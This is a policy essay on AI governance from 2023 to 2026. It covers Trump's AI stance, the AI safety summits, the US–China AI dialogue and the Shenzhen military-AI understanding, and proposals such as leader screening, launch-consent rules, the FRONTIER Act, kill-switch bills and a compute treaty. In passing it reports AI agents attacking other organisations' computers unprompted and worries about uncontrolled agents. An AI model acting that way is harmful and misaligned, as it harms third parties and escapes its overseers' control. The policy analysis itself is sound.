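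Advisers are a better explanation. Sacks and Huang both told Trump that the danger was exaggerated, which he seemed inclined to believe, and Huang's company earns more when others build AI faster. Amodei's motives are also mixed, since regulation might protect Anthropic from new competitors. The reported cut in the government's review period from 90 days to 30 is the clearest sign that disagreements among officials affected the final policy.

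The American public was more cautious about AI than Trump was. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. The Pew Research Center found that year that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Trump may have felt free to ignore these views for so long because people can hold them without basing their votes on them.

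By the autumn of 2026 that was harder. Voters made their unfavourable view of AI clear in November's midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). The article describes the new name as an attempt to repair the technology's image. Democrats won majorities in Congress, though AI was only one of the issues. The deadlines for the Accord came a month later, perhaps in response to the result or perhaps as the next step in work the Force had already begun.

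Harris, who had attended Biden's meeting with the chief executives, would probably have kept his order if she had won in 2024, so Trump made a large difference to policy. His effect on the pace of AI is less certain, because Biden's order had not stopped or delayed any model, and repealing it removed a reporting duty. His refusal in September 2026 may have mattered more, because Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, who knew the technology as well as anyone, wanted a slowdown that the government could have helped them coordinate. Without that help, each company had to decide for itself, as OpenAI did that month when it withheld its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

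## Agreements on AI between heads of government, 2023–2026

By September 2026, when Trump declined to help American AI companies slow down, heads of government had been discussing the dangers of AI for almost three years. They did so at a series of large summits, and the American and Chinese presidents also discussed AI when they met each other. None of these meetings set a binding limit on how fast anyone could develop the technology.

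### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. He had said that summer he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, although he was in no hurry to regulate companies himself. He wanted governments to agree that the most advanced models could be dangerous, to commission a shared scientific report, and to test models before companies released them. Some members of his party objected when he invited China, and he replied that a serious strategy had to include all the leading AI powers.

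Sunak got most of what he wanted. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It committed them to research and further meetings but required nothing of companies. On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers on government testing of new models. Sunak may well have been alarmed, but he was also far behind in the polls, and the summit offered him prestige with little downside, since most of the companies he was asking to be careful were American.

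At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They said they would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Emmanuel Macron hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025, and the organisers replaced "Safety" in the title with "Action". J. D. Vance, the American vice president, told the delegates that restrictions would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations, and he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Unlike Vance, Britain officially objected that the statement contained too little on global governance and national security.

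The change of tone had begun before Vance's speech made it obvious. Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that France was planning its summit well before Trump won the 2024 election. In late 2023 France had also joined Germany and Italy in opposing European rules on general-purpose models, about 18 months after proposing such rules itself. In between, the French company Mistral had become a serious AI developer, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that heavy compliance costs could kill it. Macron was president throughout, so a change in his incentives explains France's reversal better than his temperament does.

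The speech probably made other leaders less willing to press the subject. Kraus suggests that governments trying to calm their relations with Trump may avoid AI policies he dislikes. The G7's 2023 code of conduct asked AI developers to test for biological threats, but the group's June 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety".

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It focused on economic development and on giving poorer countries access to AI. Dozens of governments endorsed a voluntary declaration, this time including the United States and Britain as well as China. Agreement was wider largely because the declaration required so little of them.

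Several commitments from the first two summits outlasted the leaders who had made them, though often in a changed form.

| Commitment | Leader who made it | What happened under the next leader |
|---|---|---|
| British AI Safety Institute | Sunak | Keir Starmer kept it, renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias |
| American AI Safety Institute | Biden | Trump kept it, renamed it and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation |
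| G7 code of conduct for developers | Biden and other G7 leaders | The text still exists, but Trump's AI Action Plan criticised vague "codes of conduct" |
| Summit declarations on safety | Sunak, Biden and others | The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris, then signed a weaker text in New Delhi |

The two institutes had staff, budgets and work that security officials found useful, so the new governments had a reason to keep them, whereas a new leader would lose nothing by abandoning a declaration. Sunak's most lasting achievement was therefore probably the institute he set up at home rather than the declaration he persuaded 28 countries to sign.

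### Biden, Xi and nuclear weapons

Biden discussed AI with Xi Jinping several times, and their officials held talks on it in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not sign a joint document, but the White House and the Chinese foreign ministry each included the point in their published accounts of the meeting.

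In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. Xi and Biden gave up very little, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision. They did not define "human control" or set up a way to verify it. A president who has three minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is formally in control but might have no real chance to question it.

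Biden also had only two months left in office, and Trump had already won the election. Trump never had to ratify or renew the statement. But because both governments had published it, American and Chinese officials could still cite it after Biden left.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In May they set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The specific agreements on AI came later.

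| Meeting | What they agreed on AI | Who says so | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents | Both governments | A separate summary from each |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People should always take part in military decisions that use AI | Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary | None |

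The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's name for AI, in its fact sheet on the Washington meeting, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It promised the "next exchange" by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). That wording implies that officials had already held at least one. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports the same dialogue, incident channel and month for the next round. The match between the two accounts is good evidence that both governments accepted these terms.

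The White House said the two presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua continued to write "artificial intelligence". The name hardly matters in itself, but the discrepancy suggests a need for care in accepting an American description of what Xi has agreed to when the Chinese government has not confirmed it.

If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers without anyone telling them to, much as OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Chinese officials might think the American government had ordered the attack. A quick message through an incident channel could stop them from retaliating. Bessent had said before the summit that the two sides were discussing uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by groups outside any government.

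The governments left most details of the channel open. The news site Arab 48 noted that the White House did not specify who would run it, how it would work, or which incidents would require its use. The public accounts describe no obligation for either side to report an accident, and the side that caused one may prefer to hide it. The channel also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

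Trump and Xi also described the purpose of the talks differently. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". About a week after the meeting, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He seems to have agreed to talk with China about accidents but not to work with it to prevent them.

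### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi spoke for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. Neither government included the understanding in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster.

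Bessent described the understanding in three ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a person being involved. The first version would require human involvement even when a drone chooses a single target. The other two might let the drone choose alone if a commander had approved the wider operation.

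In any of these versions, the understanding covers more than Biden and Xi's statement, which was only about nuclear weapons. But its wording is weaker, because "involved" is a lower standard than "control". A soldier who watches a screen while software picks the targets is arguably involved. The evidence for it is also weaker, since Biden's agreement appeared in both governments' accounts, while Trump's rests on one American official's recollection in a television interview.

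Bessent had some reason to overstate the agreement. He called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, and he offered no specific results from the trade talks. But the agreement fits what Xi had agreed with Biden and what he had said in Washington, and a treasury secretary would risk embarrassment by inventing a Chinese promise. The two presidents probably did say something like this to each other. It is much less certain that they meant the same thing by it, or that either has told his generals to do anything differently.

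Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, supports the idea but wants clear limits on which decisions must stay with people. He told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. Without such limits, commanders under the pressure of war may come to rely on the AI's recommendations. An American commander would feel the same pressure, and more strongly if he believed his opponent had stopped waiting for human approval.

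Verification would also be very hard. Fermi and Rabi thought other countries could detect a hydrogen bomb test from a distance, but a drone that needs a person's approval may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other. Bessent also described the understanding as a promise by Trump and Xi alone, although Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen to meet both presidents the same day. Better wording between Washington and Beijing could not make up for leaving Russia out.

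### "Globalist" or "robust"

Earlier that day, Trump had spoken to the other APEC leaders about regulating AI, but news organisations disagree about an important word in his speech. Business Standard quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026), a Turkish report, has "globalist regulation" instead. So do VOA, the Russian agency TASS's *US opposes global regulations on artificial intelligence, Trump says*, and Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, an Indian report that quotes more of the speech.

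"Globalist" is more likely, because most of the reports have it and Trump's administration often uses it for international bodies it dislikes. An official transcript would settle the matter. The wording affects what he was rejecting, since "robust" regulation would include strong American laws, while "globalist" regulation means rules from an international body. But the sentence continued with "or anything to control or stifle SI", which covers both.

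Trump also called the technology "almost completely good" and said that people had to be careful in managing its "bad elements", which he did not name. This was slightly more cautious than his position in September, when he called the fear of robots taking over a hoax.

His administration resists international rules on AI that might slow the United States down, but accepts those that help it keep its lead. Four days before the speech, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. That week his Commerce Department proposed requiring licences before data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil could give Chinese customers access to advanced American chips.

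### Why Xi asks for restraint

In November 2025 Xi used the APEC summit in South Korea to promote a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It would help set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai. Trump had left South Korea before the summit's leaders met, and his government opposes regulating AI through international bodies. In Washington the following September, Xi told Trump that their countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and should work together to prevent its misuse (Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*).

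One explanation is that Xi is cautious. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he called for early warning and emergency response systems. That September, Chinese authorities published a framework that discussed the possibility of people losing control of AI. But the framework was guidance, and the government's binding rules have mostly served other purposes.

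The main binding rules, in force since August 2023, cover AI services that companies offer to the Chinese public. Their content must reflect "core socialist values" and must not encourage overthrowing the state. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. These requirements give the Chinese government a power over releases that Biden's order did not give the American government. But the rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they do little to restrain dangerous research in laboratories. The rules are much more consistent with a wish to control information than with a fear of runaway AI.

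Xi has also tried to speed up the use of AI. In August 2025 his government set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of the relevant markets by 2027. The government also lets companies such as DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download, although nobody can recall such a model if it proves dangerous. A leader who was very worried about losing control of AI would probably be more reluctant to allow this.

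A third explanation is China's position in the race. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in making advanced chips. A country that is behind gains from a pause because it can catch up while its rival stops, and it gains even more from an arrangement that shares the leader's technology. Xi's request that the two countries stop guarding against each other would be hard to meet without loosening American export controls. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1946, when it proposed outlawing atomic weapons while secretly building one.

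The wish for control seems to best explain China's domestic rules, and China's lagging position its proposals to other countries. The caution may also be sincere, because a party that has spent decades preventing any rival centre of power has its own reasons to fear an AI that nobody commands.

So far, Xi's words are a poor guide to his tolerance for risk. Choices that required him to give something up would be better evidence. He could forbid Chinese companies to train certain models, admit foreign inspectors to their laboratories, or keep asking for restraint after China had caught up. But even a self-interested offer can be useful to the other side if that side can check whether China keeps its word.

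### Agreements between friends

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" they would never have a problem. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two men holding hands and briefly hugging. Xi had met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

Leaders who get on well can achieve things that officials cannot. No American diplomat could have offered China an AI dialogue that Trump opposed, and Trump's liking for Xi may have made him more willing to accept one. Xi's personal word may also matter more in China than a document would. Soviet officials acted on what they believed Brezhnev wanted, and Chinese officials have at least as much reason to follow Xi's known preferences.

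Relying on Trump's friendship with Xi is a weakness because Trump's term ends in January 2029. China removed its presidential term limit in 2018, so Xi could still be in power when Trump's successor takes office. That successor will inherit any written agreements and any bodies the two governments have staffed, but not the friendship. To find out exactly what Trump and Xi had agreed about military AI, the new president would have to ask the people who were present.

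Leaders also cannot tell from friendship whether the other side is keeping a promise. Nixon and Brezhnev held a cordial summit in Moscow in May 1972, six weeks after their governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention. By then the Soviet leadership had approved the expansion of its secret biological weapons programme.

The policy could also change while both men remain in office. Jensen Huang, who had encouraged Trump to sell chips to China, resigned as head of Nvidia shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. He had admitted to an affair with a woman whom the American government was investigating for possible work with a Chinese spy agency. Business Standard reports that the scandal encouraged members of Congress who want stricter export controls. Trump defended Huang and seemed keen to keep the matter out of his talks with Xi, but he could not stop Congress, which the Democrats had just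 won, from taking it up.

The September agreements are the main attempt to build something more lasting. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, considers the leaders' personal diplomacy important. But he told reporters that talks between officials, military contacts and ways to manage a crisis could make the relationship more institutional (Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thượng đỉnh Mỹ*). At the same summit, the two governments agreed on a memorandum to improve communication between their armed forces.

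Institutions can fail too. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over its arms sales to Taiwan. A dispute over chips or tariffs could lead China to suspend the AI dialogue as well. But officials who already know one another and have an agreed procedure can restart suspended talks fairly quickly, whereas two new leaders would first have to build a friendship.

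Trump and Xi planned to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). According to Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026), American officials had cut back the summit's agenda months earlier and were treating the summit as a backdrop for that meeting. The two leaders had urgent business besides AI, since their tariff truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

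## Proposals to limit what one leader can decide

Trump and Xi can each abandon what they agreed on AI at any time. Scholars and legislators have proposed restraints that might hold even if a leader wanted to go ahead with a dangerous technology. These restraints would keep certain people out of office, require a second person's consent, write limits into law, or bind countries by treaty.

### Keeping dangerous people out of office

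Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, want to keep people with four strongly marked traits away from great power. Psychologists call these traits the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism, or manipulating others for personal gain with no regard for morality.
- Narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration.
- Psychopathy, which combines boldness, callousness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt.
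- Sadism, or taking pleasure in other people's suffering.

They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had these traits, and that a similar person in charge of an advanced AI project would be more likely to ignore warnings and skip precautions. Screening would therefore help against leaders who like to gamble or don't care who bears the loss, but it would do little about leaders who underestimate a danger or fear a rival. Brezhnev, who dreaded nuclear weapons, might well have passed the screening.

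A clever candidate can lie in an interview or on a questionnaire, so Althaus and Baumann want tests that are hard to manipulate. Testers could question former colleagues, hire investigators, or eventually use brain scans to look for pleasure, or a lack of distress, when a candidate sees others in pain. They compare this screening to the process for a top-secret security clearance, in which officials interview a person's former spouses and neighbours.

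Those who propose screening leaders for psychopathy raise many of the objections themselves. A manipulative candidate may also have charmed his colleagues, which would make their accounts of him unreliable. Researchers would have to develop the brain scans using diagnosed psychopaths, many of them prisoners, but the most dangerous people control their impulses and are never diagnosed. Governments could also falsely label their opponents as psychopaths. Oppenheimer's loss of his security clearance is a reason to take that fear seriously.

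Even a fairly accurate test, honestly run, would make many mistakes because dangerous candidates are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 candidates is dangerous, and the test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 candidates, it would flag 9 dangerous people and 99 harmless ones. That might be tolerable if there were plenty of other candidates, but the supporters of each rejected politician would suspect a plot.

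It is also uncertain how well these traits predict recklessness. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider risks "fairly weak" and note that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Some cruel rulers were cautious. Stalin killed enormous numbers of his own people, but he ended the Berlin blockade in 1949 rather than fight the United States. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Hitler was uneasy that a nuclear reaction might set the world on fire. Yet in March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's infrastructure, so a cautious ruler may become reckless when facing defeat.

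A president who could dismiss the people testing candidates could use them against challengers. The US Constitution sets the qualifications for president, so a compulsory test would probably need an amendment. If the test were voluntary, only voters could punish a candidate who refused it. Trump won in 2016 without releasing his tax returns, although major candidates had released theirs for decades.

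### Requiring a second person's consent

An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without the agreement of military advisers or Congress (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Military commanders can advise the president but must carry out a lawful order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* describes two ways to stop an illegal order. Officers must refuse an order that is plainly unlawful, but lawfulness is hard to judge in a crisis. The vice president could also take over under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, but that takes time and might require a vote in both houses of Congress.

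The proposed reforms vary in strength:

- Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* would have the president consult officials including the secretaries of defense and state and the attorney general, when time allows.
- The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act would require additional certification before some strikes, according to International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*.
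- A bill that Representative Ted Lieu helped introduce in 2017 would have stopped a president from using nuclear weapons before an enemy had done so, as Domestic Preparedness describes it.
- *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* proposes that the president, vice president and defense secretary must all agree, because consultation alone would not constrain a president enough.

None of these proposals has become law, though 61% of Americans in a poll cited by the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Whitlark (2019) argues that requiring approval from Congress or military lawyers would be misguided. The best general argument for sole authority is that a president may have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles, and an enemy might be tempted to attack if it expected the president's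 colleagues to disagree. A rule that covered only first strikes would avoid most of this problem. But some American allies rely on the threat that the United States might use nuclear weapons first to stop an invasion.

Requiring the vice president and defense secretary to consent to a launch is meant to correct a president's misjudgement or appetite for risk. Suppose the president has a 10% chance of wrongly wanting to launch in a crisis, and the other two would each independently make the same mistake 10% of the time. Requiring all three to agree cuts the chance of a wrongful launch to 0.1%. But the president chose both officials, and if each would go along with his mistake half the time, the chance is 2.5%. The rule can also block a justified order. If each of the three has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing one, the chance that at least one of them refuses is 27%.

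A president cannot dismiss the vice president, but he can replace a defense secretary who refuses consent. When Nixon ordered the firing of the prosecutor investigating Watergate in 1973, the attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line obeyed. If a president ignored the joint consent rule, it would be up to officers to refuse his order. Their decision would at least be easier than it is now, because they could check for a missing approval instead of judging whether an attack was lawful.

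Speed matters less for a technology programme. Truman's advisers debated the hydrogen bomb for almost four months, which was long enough for a second person to study the question. Deciding which steps should need consent is harder, because a programme consists of hundreds of budgets, contracts and appointments. A consent rule would work best for steps that are difficult to undo, such as a first full-scale test or the publication of a dangerous method.

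Requiring other people to approve a leader's decision would not help when everyone with a veto faces the same pressures. Truman's secretaries of state and defense both recommended the hydrogen bomb. The requirement also would not help when the danger comes from private companies and the leader does nothing. When Trump declined to help AI companies slow down in September 2026, he did not need to issue an order, so there was nothing for anyone else to veto.

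### Boards that a president can dismiss

Congress has often tried to protect regulators by letting presidents dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The U.S. Supreme Court removed much of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. President Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission because their service did not fit his priorities. The court ruled 6–3 that he could, because the commission exercises executive power when it makes and enforces binding rules.

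On the same day, the court let a governor of the Federal Reserve keep her post for now. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the country's tradition of shielding central banking from politics. A new AI regulator could hardly rely on such a tradition. The proposed life sciences board would decide which research the government may fund, so a president could probably dismiss its members too, even if the bill forbade it.

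Congress can still decide what happens after a dismissal. If a law forbids a project until a board approves it, dismissing the board stops the project, unless the president can install temporary members. British embryo law requires this kind of prior approval. If a law allows a project until an official objects, a president can let it proceed by dismissing that official or telling him to do nothing.

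### Bills for the next Congress

The most detailed American proposal on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, takes the permissive approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published it in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out three levels of duties, each adding to those before it.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
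|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun training a model that uses more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI, over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, with an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI, over three years | Give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to unredacted records |

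The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Like the calculation for the whole country in the earlier worked example, this test includes harm to other people, so companies would have to consider it. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

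A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to court. Breaking the order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

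The powers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would restrain companies much more than they would restrain a president. The secretary appoints the official who licenses the verifiers, and the president can dismiss the secretary. The bill allows the secretary to act on a warning but does not require it, so a president could probably have a warning ignored. The bill also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a government weapons project would be largely exempt.

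The duties to report and to undergo audits would be harder for a president to neutralise. State attorneys general who joined the scheme could sue for fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, even if the federal government did nothing.

The bill may also require too much of organisations that hardly exist. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists the many jobs the bill gives one new office, from licensing verifiers to reviewing incident reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that an independent private market for checking AI developers does not yet exist.

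Other members and members-elect have different plans, several of which Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut their models down. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a slowdown.
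- Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable when their AI does something that would be unlawful for a person.
- Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until there is a federal agency to protect the public.
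- Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed proposes an independent safety agency and a ban on AI systems that design more capable ones.

Liability would make the people who take the risk bear the loss, and incident reports would improve everyone's estimate of the danger. But neither would stop somebody who understood the danger and wanted to go ahead anyway. Stopping them would take a shutdown order or a ban. Under Lieu's bill, the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown, but the president can fire the secretary.

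### The chance against a veto

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and plan many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each house. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore predicts more hearings and narrow measures than sweeping new law. Sponsors may do better by attaching their proposals to a defence or spending bill that Trump needs to sign.

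Voters have given both parties some reason to act. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The Associated Press reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing limits, but that in early December there was still no agreement on the core of a law.

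A version of the FRONTIER Act is probably the most likely of the broader safety bills to become law. It has sponsors from both parties, and its audits resemble what the companies promised in the White House Accord. ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026) reports that the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 urged Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". The bill would instead put a new official in the Commerce Department, which Trump might accept.

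The bill would override parts of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. That might persuade Trump to sign it, but it could also lose Democratic votes, because most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. The bill would also replace legal duties, which a president cannot easily weaken, with a system run by his own appointees.

LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Like the bill for a life sciences board, it will expire in January unless Congress passes it first.

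### A treaty on AI

A treaty is the only one of these designs that directly addresses the fear that a rival will go ahead, because American law cannot stop a Chinese company. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that governments already have a legal duty to act. Under the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, a government should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious and irreversible harm. They combine this principle with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them, and conclude that states must regulate AI that might cause human extinction.

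They accept that experts disagree about the size of the danger and that lawyers disagree about exactly what the principle requires. Even if they are right, a duty to regulate does not settle how strict the rules must be. A president could pass a weak law and claim to have complied, or argue that falling behind China was the greater danger. It is also unclear who could enforce the duty. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The argument may carry more weight with European governments, whose citizens can take claims to the European Court of Human Rights.

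A new treaty could specifically address the danger of extinction from AI. Druzin and colleagues note that the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which binds the countries that ratify it, does not. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested an agency for the most advanced AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA's 35-country board appoints its director with the approval of the wider membership. If an AI agency worked the same way, no single leader could dismiss its head, though powerful countries could still withhold money.

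Such an agency might enforce a limit on the computing used to train a model. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A data centre of that size is expensive and uses a lot of electricity, so it is much easier to find than a laboratory growing anthrax. Inspectors could count the chips, compare sales records with deliveries and examine records of what each centre had run.

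The same chips also run ordinary services, so inspectors would have to see a company's private records to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work. The Bush administration raised a similar worry about commercial secrets when it rejected inspections for biological weapons. More efficient training methods could also undermine the limit. If training became twice as efficient every year, after three years a company could build an equally capable model with about 3,600 chips, so the limit would have to fall over time. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

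A leader can leave a treaty or ignore it. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors could not prevent either decision, but a breach or withdrawal can give other countries warning. If a treaty required a country to give a year's notice before exceeding a limit on computing power, its rivals would have time to respond and so less reason to break the limit first.

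### The case against stronger restraints

The people a board regulates may come to control it. Few specialists can judge a frontier model, and many of them have worked for AI companies or hope to. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that sold them. The FRONTIER Act would bar companies and their auditors from having a financial interest in each other, but would let the companies pay for the audits. A board under such control can be worse than no board, because its approval reassures everyone else.

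Delay can also kill people. Suppose a new AI system would save 100,000 lives a year through better medicine. Delaying it six months for a review would lead to 50,000 deaths. To prevent at least as many deaths as it causes, the review would have to cut the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people by at least half a percentage point. Some reviews might reduce the risk that much, but many could not.

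A regulator has an incentive to delay, since the public will blame it for an accident it allowed but seldom for a patient who died waiting for a treatment. A leader has the opposite incentive, to hurry, and combining the two will not necessarily produce a sensible decision. If only one country reviews its projects, it may also lose its lead to a less careful government, and then its rules will no longer protect its own citizens. Deadlines for decisions would reduce the harm from delay, but they would not remove the fear of falling behind a rival, which is why opponents of national rules keep bringing up China.

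A power that can restrain leaders can also be used for a leader's own ends. For example, a president who controlled the secretary of commerce could threaten to suspend the models of a company that had criticised him. The FRONTIER Act's written findings, time limits and court review would make this harder. The act would also allow federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through its emergency orders. This might limit improvised bans like the one on Anthropic's models.

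Putting the power outside the president's control creates other problems. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court argued that voters need to know whom to blame, and that officials who are free of the president often end up answering to Congress instead. A board that nobody could remove might also block useful work for years or favour the companies its members liked. This danger would be smaller if the board could only delay a decision and publish its reasons, with an elected body keeping the final word, but a determined president could then still push a decision through.

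The risk of misuse is greatest with a world agency. People can challenge a national regulator in court or vote for a government that will replace it, and companies can move abroad. An agency that controlled the world's advanced computing might leave them none of these options. Althaus and Baumann fear that a malevolent ruler could use advanced technology to hold power permanently. An agency that could only inspect and report would be much safer, but countries could defy it more easily.
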